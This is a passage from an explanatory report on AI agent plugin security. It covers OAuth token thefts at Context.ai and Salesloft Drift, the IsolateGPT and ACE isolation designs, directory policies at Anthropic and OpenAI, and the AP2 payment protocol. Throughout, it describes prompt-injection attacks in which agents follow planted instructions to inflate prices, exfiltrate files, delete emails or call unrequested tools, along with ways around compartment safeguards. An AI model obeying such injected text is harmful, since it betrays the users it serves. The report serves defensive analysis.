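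A better model would have made no difference either, because the model took no part in the attack. The incident is evidence about stored access, and the same attack would have worked if Context.ai had sold a calendar app without AI. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security company Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that using such tokens also triggers no login alert or request for a second login step. From Google's side, an application was using permissions the employee had given it.

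Suppose the accountant gives each of her ten clients a separate OpenClaw gateway that requires approval for payments above $100, then connects all ten bank accounts to one online bookkeeping plugin. The plugin's supplier now holds all ten bank tokens, even though the clients' gateways are separate. A thief who copies the tokens from the supplier can order a $9,000 payment from each account without triggering an approval request.

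A check at the bank, like Stripe's approvals in its Dashboard, would still apply, but the approval request has to reach the owner by a route the attacker doesn't control. At Vercel, the attacker took over an employee's whole Workspace account, so they could have opened a confirmation link sent to the employee's work email.

Choosing plugins more carefully would probably not have helped much. Unlike the publisher of postmark-mcp, Context.ai was itself a victim, so a review of its product could have found nothing malicious and missed the danger.

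### Drift: hundreds of organisations at once

Eight months earlier, a similar theft had affected far more organisations. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers on company websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

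According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers then exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Google's written report gives no number of victims, but Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce referred to a small number of customers, and by September The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. The 700 may include organisations that lost nothing, and the 22 excludes any that did not confirm it publicly, so the true figure is probably between the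 two.

Tyler McLellan, another of the report's authors, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. This is the same fault as the accountant's one credential for ten bank accounts, but on a much larger scale and at a company that most of the victims' security staff could not inspect.

Attackers first got in through a supplier in 5% of the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify the entry point, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Stolen OAuth tokens can account for only part of that 5%. But counting investigations understates the harm from supplier break-ins, since one theft from a supplier can affect hundreds of companies.

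### What limits a stolen token, and at what cost

If *k* is a stolen token and Scope(*k*) is everything it permits, then

Reach = ⋃ Scope(*k*), taken over every *k* that the thief can decrypt, that is still valid, and that the service accepts from him

This is only the first step, because the thief can extend that reach with any password found within it. The attackers in the Drift thefts were looking for such passwords, and the attack on Vercel got as far as customers' keys. Still, the formula shows four places to intervene: scope, decryption, validity and acceptance.

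Narrow permissions limit what a thief can reach with a stolen token. In the Drift thefts, the attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues say that these could open only the mailboxes that companies had specifically connected to Drift. At Vercel, "Allow All" gave the thief much more access. But even a narrow permission can expose a lot. An agent that handles invoices has to read email, and many services send password resets and login links by email, so a thief with the agent's access could use them to get into other accounts.

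Narrow permissions make an agent less convenient. If the bookkeeping plugin may prepare payments but not send them, a thief with its token can't send them either, but the accountant has to release each one at the bank. At 200 payments a week, that removes much of the reason for having an agent. A company can also block employees from connecting applications that an administrator hasn't approved. Someone then has to review every request, and impatient employees may use their personal accounts for work instead.

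Services often issue an access token that soon expires and a *refresh token* that the supplier can exchange for new access tokens, sometimes for months. Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but this achieves little if the thief also has the refresh token. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* describes Context.ai as storing long-lived refresh tokens, though Arcade sells a product for handling such tokens and Context.ai has not published these details. Changing a password may not help, since Trend Micro notes that tokens of this kind remain valid afterward.

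If every grant lapsed after a day, each of the ten clients would have to sign in on about 250 working days a year, for a total of about 2,500 sign-ins. A bill due on Sunday would go unpaid if nobody had signed in. Daily expiry could also protect clients less than it appears to, because the Drift attackers used a program to export the data and may not have needed more than a day for each victim.

A service can also reject a token sent by the wrong program. It ties each token to a cryptographic key when issuing it and requires a signature from that key with every request, so a copied token is useless without the key. But if the key is in the same cloud environment as the token, a thief can copy both. Special hardware can prevent the key from being copied, although an intruder who is still inside the supplier's systems could use the hardware to sign requests. If the tokens had been tied to a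 key held in such hardware, shutting down the AWS environment would have ended the intruder's use of them.

The supplier and the service must both support this method, so a supplier can't introduce it alone for every application its agents use. The supplier must also maintain the hardware, and losing the key would disconnect all its customers. An easier alternative is to monitor where requests come from. Trend Micro advises companies to investigate when an approved application's token is used from an unfamiliar network address, but suppliers sometimes change their addresses, so some alarms will be false.

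Arcade reasons that, since the stolen tokens worked, either Context.ai's encryption didn't cover them or the intruder could also reach the key. Separate encryption keys for each customer would reduce the number of tokens a thief can decrypt, but only if no single server can use all the keys. A server that runs agents for every customer day and night normally can, so the supplier has to run a separate process for each customer, with access to that customer's key only. An intruder in one process would then get one customer's tokens instead of those of 700 organisations. As with OpenClaw's Fleet, the drawbacks are that the supplier pays for many separate processes and that their administrator can still reach every key.

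Context.ai's product for large companies runs on the customer's own systems. Context.ai says the incident did not affect those installations. That fits the design, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked. Each customer has to install, update and protect its own copy, which is realistic for a bank but much less so for a small business.

Only the first of these limits is mostly under the customer's control. The other three depend on the supplier and the services it connects to, and a customer usually can't see whether they are in place. The accountant can, however, look through the list of applications connected to her accounts and revoke those she no longer needs. Trend Micro suggests revoking any that nobody has used for 90 days. This takes a few minutes, and she may occasionally have to reconnect an application, but a revoked token is useless to anyone who later steals it from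 the supplier.

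## IsolateGPT: a separate compartment for each plugin

Revoking unused connections reduces what a supplier can lose, but the model usually still reads the remaining plugins' descriptions and results in one context. Text from one plugin can therefore change what the model does with another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), first posted under the name SecGPT, describes a system that runs each plugin in its own compartment, with its own model context and memory. Compartments can exchange messages only through a central component, and only with the user's permission.

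### Interference in a shared context

To show the problem, Wu and colleagues built two ride-hailing plugins, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and an agent that loaded both into one context. Quick Ride contained an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. The model followed it, so the user saw a false price for Metro Hail.

Plugins can also interfere with each other without an attacker. In another test, one plugin's instructions were to treat every request as a prompt for fiction, and another's were to diagnose symptoms factually. A user who reported fatigue and pain got a mixture of story and diagnosis. In a third test, a flight-booking plugin made a vague request for personal information, and the model sent it details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had shared earlier to make a medical appointment.

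These tests used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied the third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, which numbered 888 by May 2026. They wrote a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app. When the user asked for viewpoints in Tokyo, the sightseeing app answered properly but also posted a message into the conversation saying that the user really needed to go to Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, the model searched for them in Osaka. In another version, the posted message made the model call the hotel app at once, without the user asking for a hotel.

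Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models that Wang and colleagues tried, although one model needed different wording. They report no success rates, and the hotel app could only search. They also found two undocumented settings that let an app hide its message from the user and give that message the same priority as the platform's own instructions. None of the third-party apps whose code they could analyse used these settings, but OpenAI had not removed the settings when the paper appeared.

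Other agents work this way too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that in the agents it examined, tools called one after another shared a context, and no agent had a deliberate policy for isolating the tools.

### One request through two plugins

Suppose a user asks an agent to email John Doe the file annual_report.pdf from a cloud drive. If the plugins share a context, the model reads both plugins' descriptions, calls the drive plugin, and passes the file to the email plugin with no safeguard between the two calls.

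IsolateGPT calls its central component the *hub* and each compartment a *spoke*. The hub has a model for planning, a memory of all the user's conversations, and an *operator*, which is ordinary program code that carries messages. Each compartment has one plugin and its own model, memory and operator. It runs as a separate process with restricted access to the operating system, and can connect only to its plugin's own web domain. The request then goes through these steps:

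1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the plugins' descriptions. It selects the email plugin as the main one and the drive plugin as a helper.
2. The hub finds the data that the email plugin will need, such as John's address. If the user agrees, it passes this data and the request to the email compartment.
3. The email compartment's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file. It can read a list of functions the system supports, but not which plugins are installed. Its operator asks the hub for the file function.
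4. The hub checks this against its own plan and asks the user for permission, with a warning if the plan did not include the drive. It then sends back the required format for the request and the reply, with a temporary identifier instead of the drive plugin's name.
5. The email compartment fills in the request for annual_report.pdf, and the hub forwards it with the user's consent.
6. The drive compartment's operator checks the format, and its model fetches the file. The hub returns the file, again with the user's consent.
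7. The email compartment attaches the file. The user approves the email before it goes out, as IsolateGPT requires for any irreversible action.

The extra steps matter when one of the plugins reads something malicious. Wu and colleagues sent the user an email containing instructions for the agent to take a sensitive document from the drive, send it to the attacker, and delete both emails. When the plugins shared a context, the agent did all of this. In IsolateGPT, the email compartment needed the user's permission to access the drive, and the attack failed because the test assumed that the user would refuse.

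### Attacks and completed tasks

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from InjecAgent, a public collection of prompt injections. The table combines their results into three groups.

| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded with a shared context | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another plugin do harm | 510 | 23% | 6% |
| Steal another plugin's data | 544 | 34% | 15% |
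| Steal data from the agent's memory | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things, because a permission request leads to a successful attack only if the user approves it. Every request carried a warning. If the user approved half of them anyway, up to 3.8% of the attacks would succeed, and if she approved them all, up to 7.6%. Even a careless user would have been safer on this test than with a shared context. However, Wu and colleagues don't report how often harmless requests got the same warning.

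The compartments did not make the agent worse at its tasks. Both designs gave the right final answer in every test with one plugin or with several plugins that worked separately, and in 95% of tests where plugins had to share data. The tasks were artificial, though. In one set, the agent had to spell out words using 26 plugins that each typed a single letter of the alphabet.

### Added time and cost

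| Type of request | Requests | Shared context | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several plugins, working separately | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several plugins, sharing data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues report that the added time was under 30% for about three quarters of requests. That share depends on the mix of requests, and 62 of the 103 needed one plugin or none. For an agent that reads an invoice with one plugin and pays it with another, a doubling of the time is a better estimate. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

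Most of the added time goes on planning and retrieving data from memory, which each compartment does for itself. The test started every compartment from nothing, so one that stayed open between requests would be faster. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes another way to save time, by starting to prepare a separate context while the main agent is still writing the instructions for it. However, the IsolateGPT test granted every permission automatically, so its times don't include waiting for a person.

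Newer, faster models should reduce the absolute delay, but the ratio may not change much because the shared-context agent gets faster too. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) still gives the original figure of under 30%.

### Where the results meet

Separate compartments don't help much at the point where the agent has to combine their results. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT with the same pair of ride-hailing services:

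- One plugin returned a message saying that all fare plugins were compromised. The agent stopped before calling the other plugin and reported a technical problem.
- Quick Ride returned instructions along with its fare, and the agent reported an inflated fare for Metro Hail.
- Quick Ride's description told the planning model to leave Metro Hail out, and the user saw only Quick Ride's fare.

The second attack produces almost the same false price that IsolateGPT prevented in its own test. In that test, the instruction seems to have been in Quick Ride's description, which stayed in Quick Ride's compartment. The second attack puts the instruction in the result, which has to leave the compartment to be useful.

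The two papers differ on what happens next. Li and colleagues describe a model in the hub that reads each result and chooses the next step. Wu and colleagues describe the hub's message handling as ordinary code, and say that an empty compartment with its own model compares the fares. In both accounts, a model has to read both results together, so one result can affect how the model reports the other.

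The third attack breaks IsolateGPT's assumption that somebody has already reviewed the descriptions, more than it breaks a mechanism. That is a lot to assume of an open registry, given how much the scanners on ClawHub disagree.

Wang and colleagues argue that no version of this design can fully close the gap. An operating system can check a message between two programs without acting on its contents, but a language model has to read the message to check it, and may follow an instruction inside it. IsolateGPT reduces the problem by requiring fixed formats, so that code can check a date or a number, and leaves the user to check free text.

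ACE, Li and colleagues' alternative, takes the model out of this position. It plans from the user's request alone, before reading any plugin's description. The plan is a short program that names the kinds of plugin needed, such as one to load a document and one to summarise it. ACE then matches these to installed plugins, judging each one separately so that no plugin can exclude another. While the plan runs, ACE passes results between plugins as plain data and never puts them in a model's prompt.

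None of the 1,054 InjecAgent attacks made ACE call a plugin the attacker chose. But ACE completed only 75% of the users' tasks with its best pair of models, and between 47% and 68% when one model did all the planning. Qu and colleagues say that planning without outside content severely restricts an agent whose decisions depend on what its tools return.

A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee correct data. If the bakery's owner asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan correctly includes reading the account number and sending money to that account. If an attacker has substituted their own account number, it is still valid text, and ACE's check on the order of calls would let the payment through.

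### Tool integrity

In their May 2026 position paper, Qu and colleagues define a stricter requirement, *tool integrity*. Every plugin or script must stay within its declared interface and documented behaviour, with no hidden side effects such as reading unrelated files, contacting undisclosed servers or running extra commands. The system must enforce this each time the plugin runs.

The difference from a compartment can be written in two lines. If Effects(*p*, *c*) is everything that plugin *p* does in response to call *c*, then

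a compartment requires Effects(*p*, *c*) ⊆ Allowed(*p*)

tool integrity requires Effects(*p*, *c*) ⊆ Declared(*p*, *c*)

Allowed(*p*) is the same for every call. For an email plugin, it has to include sending mail to any address the user might need. Declared(*p*, *c*) covers only what this call should do, such as sending this text to John. An action in Allowed(*p*) but not in Declared(*p*, *c*) misuses properly granted authority, and a compartment permits it, which is how postmark-mcp worked.

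Qu and colleagues did not rate IsolateGPT. It would probably get the same partial rating as the sandboxes they rated, since it blocks access to unrelated files and most outside servers but can't distinguish proper emails from improper ones. They consider it promising to run plugins in a monitored environment and check whether they behave as declared, though harmful code that waits for a trigger could pass this test.

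A malicious plugin may be able to do harm without exceeding its role. *Les Dissonances* (2025) describes tools that do a useful job, such as checking for prompt injection or handling other tools' errors, and steal or corrupt only the data they receive for that job. Such a tool would still receive that data in a compartment, because the user would have good reason to approve the request. The attacker also doesn't need to be a skilled programmer. *MalTool* (2026) describes a system that uses a coding model to write malicious tools and automatically checks that each one works.

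IsolateGPT also leaves attacks within a single plugin out of scope. An email plugin has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, so an injected instruction can make it search the mailbox for the bakery's payroll and propose emailing it out, without involving another compartment. The only remaining protection is the user's approval of the outgoing message.

### When every exchange needs approval

In the strictest setting, each exchange between two compartments needs three approvals, one for asking the hub, one for the request and one for the reply. Suppose the accountant's payment plugin gets each invoice from the mail plugin and each conversion from the exchange-rate plugin. Each payment then needs seven approvals, six for the two exchanges and one for the payment itself. At 200 payments a week, she would answer 1,400 prompts. Even at ten seconds each, which is little time to inspect an invoice,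 that would take almost four hours.

Some of these prompts are avoidable. Code can check an exchange rate, since it is only a number. IsolateGPT also lets the user approve all exchanges between two plugins for a session or permanently. Permanent approval never covers irreversible actions, so she would still spend about 33 minutes a week on 200 prompts. But once she has approved all exchanges between a mail plugin and a payment plugin, a mail plugin that has read a malicious email could send false invoice details to the payment plugin without a prompt. Her last chance to notice would be the payment approval, when the false details are already in the request.

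Li and colleagues criticise IsolateGPT for tiring its users in this way. Most of its developers later worked on the problem in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in various situations. Participants often allowed too much or too little, but their choices were consistent enough to predict. A system that combined a language model with the choices of similar users predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate.

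If such a system were equally accurate on the accountant's 1,200 weekly decisions about exchanges, it would get about 180 wrong. Some of those errors would only block a harmless exchange. The others would pass on data she would have refused to share, and she would no longer get a prompt. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't estimate how well software could predict which payments a person would approve.

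## Anthropic's directory: plugins accepted, payments excluded

IsolateGPT limits what a plugin can do after a user has installed it. A company that runs a plugin directory can act earlier by refusing to list some plugins. Anthropic's directory for Claude accepts plugins from outside developers but excludes those that move money. It has no similar rule for plugins that send messages.

### Rules for getting listed

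Anthropic (2026) sets the conditions in its Software Directory Policy, dated 15 April. The policy covers MCP servers (which Anthropic calls *connectors*), skills and other plugins. Anthropic reviews them before listing and keeps reviewing them afterwards, and developers may have to fix problems to stay in the directory. Several of the rules would apply to plugins like those in the earlier cases:

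- A tool's description must match exactly what the tool does. The hidden blind copy in postmark-mcp would have broken this rule.
- People must be able to read all of a plugin's instructions, with nothing hidden or encoded.
- A plugin must not interfere with Claude's use of other plugins, as Quick Ride did when it raised its rival's fare.
- A plugin must not have Claude fetch instructions from outside sources, as the Moltbook skill did.
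- Developers must own or control the services their plugins connect to. The publisher of postmark-mcp didn't control Postmark, so a reviewer who checked this could have refused even the first, honest versions.

Anthropic's earlier MCP Directory Policy covered only MCP servers. Anthropic already excluded payments there, but some of the other terms were different.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Policy of April 2026 |
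|---|---|---|
| Payments | Excluded | Excluded unless Anthropic permits them in writing |
| Future of the exclusions | Anthropic "will revisit" them | Anthropic "may revisit" them |
| Hidden instructions | No specific rule | Banned |
| Automation across unrelated services | Excluded, with limited exceptions | No general exclusion |

Anthropic therefore relaxed one exclusion and kept the one on payments. The change from "will" to "may" could mean Anthropic is less committed to lifting that exclusion, or it could just be more cautious drafting.

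### How much the review checks

By default, Anthropic reviews a connector only by automatically scanning it for compliance with the policy, then lists it as a Community connector. It may select connectors that seem especially useful for a slower review, in which reviewers test every tool, and label those Verified. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterwards.

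Anthropic has more control over plugin bundles, which are packages of files from a GitHub repository. It scans each new version, holds some for a person to read, and by default has a reviewer publish each one. If postmark-mcp had been a bundle containing its own code, version 1.0.16 would have gone through a scan and a reviewer before reaching anyone. The publisher could have added the same line to a connector on his own server without submitting anything.

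OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its directory for ChatGPT. According to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tool definitions and compares them with the published ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until then. But OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of the server's code, and changes to that code take effect immediately. Adding a blind copy in the code wouldn't change the tool's definition, so this comparison wouldn't detect it.

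### Which payments the exclusion covers

The policy excludes plugins that transfer money, cryptocurrency or other assets, or that carry out financial transactions for users. Anthropic's current checklist for connector developers still rules out transfers, but it doesn't mention carrying out transactions or the possibility of written permission.

How the exclusion applies to shopping is less clear. Anthropic has listed connectors for Instacart, Uber Eats, Booking.com and StubHub. According to Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*, Claude is designed to check with the user before it books or buys anything, and *How Claude suggests connected apps* adds that users confirm the details in any app with a purchase flow. Anthropic hasn't explained why the exclusion doesn't rule out these connectors. The companies may have written permission, or Anthropic may not count a purchase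 that the user confirms in the seller's app as one that the plugin executes.

Anthropic's own products also differ in whether they can make payments. Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's personal finance feature can read balances and transactions but can't pay or transfer money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives retailers code for building shopping agents but leaves checkout to them and their partners. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that in Duet, a research preview for small businesses, Claude pays for each purchase with a virtual card from Stripe's Link wallet after the owner approves it. Duet can also issue refunds through Stripe's MCP server.

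Anthropic is willing to let Claude handle payments through a partner Anthropic has chosen, and to let plugins submitted by any developer do many other things. But it has postponed letting those plugins move users' money.

### Possible reasons

Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for excluding payments. The same list excludes plugins that generate video or serve advertisements, so security was not its only purpose, and the reasons for excluding payments could be partly commercial. Several security and legal reasons are also plausible.

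The most obvious reason for excluding payments is that a victim may never recover money sent to a thief. Anthropic also restricts irreversible actions elsewhere, forbidding connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance to enable irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. One possible reason confirmation isn't enough for payments is that a plugin's code can send a different request from the model's request that the user confirmed, which is the weakness postmark-mcp exploited.

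Liability could also matter. The directory's terms require developers to cover any claims arising from their software, but this promise is worth little if the developer has no assets or has disappeared with the money. A customer who lost $9,000 through a listed plugin would probably complain to Anthropic first.

Payment plugins are also hard to review properly. Anthropic acknowledges on its plugin page that there are limits to what it can review. A reviewer can test whether a tool pays the right account during the review, but not whether it will still do so after the developer changes the server or when a payment is large enough to be worth stealing.

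The exclusion may also reduce what a thief could get from Anthropic. Anthropic keeps the OAuth tokens for its users' remote connectors in an encrypted central vault. If a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests the ones published by the connector's login server, which Anthropic says may be broader than necessary. After the token thefts at Context.ai and Salesloft, a company could reasonably want to store as few payment tokens as possible. Some risk would remain, since users can still connect payment services that aren't in the directory.

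### Why messages are treated differently

Irreversibility alone can't justify excluding payments and accepting messages, because a bank can sometimes recover a transfer but nobody can recall an email. A gate can also check payments more easily, by comparing the amount with a limit and the account with a list, whereas the harm in a message usually depends on what the text means. Messages can lose people money too, for example if a plugin changes the account number on an invoice.

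The better argument for treating payments and messages differently is that an attacker who controls a payment plugin can take money directly. Stolen mail is valuable only if it contains something the thief can use or sell, and a false invoice works only if somebody pays it. Users would also lose much more from a ban on messages, since plugins for email, chat, calendars and project management all send something to other people.

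These seem good enough reasons to be stricter about payments, but they don't justify letting an agent send messages without asking the user first. Whether Claude asks depends on how the developer labels each tool. Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking each time, but always asks before running one labelled destructive. Anthropic's checklist defines a destructive tool as one that modifies or deletes data. A tool that sends email isn't read-only, but it doesn't clearly modify or delete data either, and the checklist has no separate rule for it.

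OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* have a clearer rule, which requires developers to label a tool destructive if it can make irreversible "sends or transactions". If Anthropic adopted that wording, a correctly labeled email tool would always trigger a prompt. Users would see more prompts, which they may learn to approve without reading, but Anthropic wouldn't have to exclude any plugins.

### What the policy can't control

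Developers write the labels, so a dishonest developer could label a payment tool read-only to let Claude run it without asking. This would break the directory's rules, but the main obstacle for a Community connector is an automatic scan. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers forbid clients from trusting labels from untrusted servers, so Anthropic is in effect treating a server that passes the scan as trustworthy enough. OpenAI tells developers that labels don't replace authorization checks or human confirmation.

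The policy also doesn't cover connectors from outside the directory. Anyone who has a connector's web address can add it to Claude as a *custom connector*, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed. Anthropic supports developers who list a version with safe defaults and give enterprise customers a separate address for one with more permissions. Anthropic doesn't mention payments there, but a bank could presumably list a connector that reads balances and privately offer customers another that makes payments.

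Skills and plugin bundles from outside the directory get some checking, but only on Enterprise plans, so an accountant on a smaller plan wouldn't get it. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scan that blocks an uploaded skill or plugin if it finds malicious content. The scan doesn't cover MCP servers or anything installed before the customer turned it on. None of Anthropic's rules apply to someone who runs OpenClaw and installs skills from ClawHub.

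### OpenAI allows purchases but not transfers

OpenAI also bans plugins that transfer money or cryptocurrency or execute investment trades. It explicitly allows plugins to sell physical goods, but not digital products or subscriptions. The standard method is to send the buyer to the seller's own website to pay.

OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* describes two ways to pay without leaving ChatGPT. A plugin can show the cards the customer has saved with that seller, and the customer picks one and confirms. For a few selected marketplaces, ChatGPT instead opens its own payment sheet and sends the seller a token for the chosen payment method when the customer presses the buy button. Plugins generally may not collect card details themselves.

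OpenAI doesn't explain why it separates purchases from transfers, but the harm from purchases is easier to limit. OpenAI has verified the developer's identity, and the buyer sees the items and the total. A person has to confirm the payment, so injected text can't complete a purchase on its own. A tool for general transfers could send money to any account. A dishonest seller could still charge a saved card more than the plugin displayed, because the seller's server makes the charge. But the customer had already trusted that seller with the card, and can dispute the charge.

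Like Anthropic, OpenAI has presented its limits as temporary. OpenAI described sales of physical goods through outside websites as an "early phase" in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, and said it was exploring digital goods. It has since moved further towards leaving checkout to sellers. Mishra (2026), in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*, cites a CNBC report that OpenAI was moving away from Instant Checkout, its tool for buying inside ChatGPT, in favour of apps run by retailers.

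None of this helps the accountant much, because she wants to pay suppliers' invoices and neither company's ordinary rules allow plugins that transfer money. A listed plugin could perhaps prepare the payments, but she would still have to release each one at the bank.

### Would exclusion drive people to unreviewed plugins?

The main objection to the exclusion is that people who want their agents to pay will install a payment plugin from somewhere else that hasn't even been scanned. Impostors can also benefit when there is no official listing, as one did when Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm.

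A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a share *p* of payment plugins are malicious, and review would stop a share *c* of those. If the directory lists payment plugins, a person who installs one at random gets a malicious one with a probability of roughly (1 − *c*)*p*. If the directory excludes them, a share *s* of the same people install one from elsewhere, and the average probability is *sp*. Exclusion therefore protects these people better only if

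*s* < 1 − *c*

In the tests by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of real malicious skills. If directory review worked that well, excluding payment plugins would be safer only if fewer than about 12% of people got them elsewhere. But VirusTotal was scanning files, and a directory usually can't inspect the code on a developer's server, so the share caught, *c*, could be much lower for connectors. If review stopped only 30% of the malicious ones, exclusion would be safer as long as fewer than 70% of people went elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured either number for payment plugins.

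The formula also leaves out people who would install a payment plugin only because the directory offered one. Claude can suggest any listed connector during a conversation but never suggests a custom one. Listing payment plugins would therefore show them to many people who hadn't looked for one, and some would probably assume the plugins were safe because they were listed, which an automatic scan doesn't justify. Someone who gets a connector's address from their own bank's website has a better reason to trust it.

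Excluding payments seems more cautious while the default check is an automatic scan, but the reason to exclude them weakens if the platform can make the payment itself. Amazon offers developers such a service. According to The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments*, the buyer must approve the exact items and total for every charge, and the service keeps a signed record of the approval that the agent can't change. Buyers enter their card details in the payment provider's form, so the agent never receives them.

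A directory could use the same arrangement for plugins. The plugin would propose a payment, and the platform would show it to the user and send the approved version to the bank. Because the plugin wouldn't handle the payment after approval, it couldn't change $90 to $9,000. It could still propose the wrong account, and the user would have to notice the error before approving.

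## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed permission to spend

A platform that controls both the approval screen and the payment can send an approved payment to the bank unchanged. But an agent, a shop, a digital wallet and a payment processor often belong to different organisations, and each needs to know what the buyer approved. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. The buyer signs a record of what the agent may do, and the other parties check that record instead of trusting the agent.

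The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. AP2 therefore treats every language model and agent as a possible attacker and aims to limit how much a manipulated agent can spend.

### Five roles and two kinds of permission

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides a purchase among five roles. The *shopping agent* finds and buys products. The *merchant* supplies the order. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment methods. The *merchant payment processor* takes the payment for the merchant. The *trusted surface* is the screen where the buyer gives consent, and it must run without a language model. The other roles may use language models, but they must run the protocol's required checks in ordinary code.

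The Agent Payments Protocol calls a signed permission a *mandate*. A *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *Payment Mandate* covers what the agent may spend and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. According to the documentation for UCP (the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles the rest of an online order), the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

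Both kinds can be open or closed. An *open* mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, and a *closed* mandate authorises one particular order.

### An $80 order

Suppose the bakery's owner wants a certain model of kitchen scale. She asks her agent to buy one from either of two shops when the price falls to $90 or less. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how a purchase like this works when the buyer is away:

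1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One permits one scale of that model from either shop. The other permits a payment of up to $90 to either shop from the bakery's card.
2. The trusted surface shows her both mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so only someone with the matching private key can use them. She can now leave.
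3. One shop cuts its price to $80. The agent puts the scale in a cart, and the shop signs a record of the order.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signatures, the shop and the amount, then releases a payment token for this order.
6. The shop receives the token and both Checkout Mandates. It checks that the order is the one it signed and that the owner permitted the item.
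7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes $80. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A *hash*, which is a short code computed from a record's contents, ties the documents together. If *J* is the shop's signed order and *H* is the hash function, both closed mandates must contain *H*(*J*). Between them, the shop, the credential provider and the processor accept the purchase only if

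hash in Checkout Mandate = hash in Payment Mandate = *H*(*J*)

payee ∈ allowed payees, and amount ≤ maximum

AP2 counts this limit in cents, so the last check is 8,000 ≤ 9,000. If someone changes the item or the price after the agent has signed, *H*(*J*) no longer matches and the purchase fails.

If the owner is present when the agent finds the scale, the process is shorter. The trusted surface shows her the finished $80 order, and she approves the closed mandates directly.

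The shop checks whether the order matches the items she permitted. A dishonest shop could skip that check and sell her a different scale. The credential provider might not notice, because it checks the payment limits, not the list of items. The signed records would still show the mismatch in a dispute.

The signature also may not come from the buyer's own key. In one version of the protocol's trust model, the agent's provider signs for her after she consents on its screen. This is simpler to set up, but the shop has to trust the provider to have asked her. One company may also take on several or all of the five roles, which makes the checks less independent than if a separate company filled each role.

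### What changed in April 2026

AP2's original roadmap for version 0.1 covered card payments with the buyer present. That version used three records: an Intent Mandate for the buyer's goals, a Cart Mandate for the order and a Payment Mandate for the charge. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases without the buyer present and stronger defences against *replay*, in which someone reuses an old permission. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

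AP2 is most useful when the agent buys while the user is away. If she approves the final order herself, an ordinary web checkout can often replace the protocol's steps, according to AP2's specification. When she is away, the open mandates are the only signed record of what she wanted. But she has approved only limits, and the agent decides which order to place within them.

A manipulated agent might also use one open mandate twice, buying an $80 scale from each shop. Under the specification, an agent may present the mandate again only if the first attempt was rejected, and code outside the model should enforce this. Credential providers, card networks and processors may refuse the second order, but the protocol's security guidance doesn't require them to. If the agent's safeguard failed and nobody else refused the order, the bakery could pay $160 under a mandate limited to $90.

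### Limits that payment providers enforce

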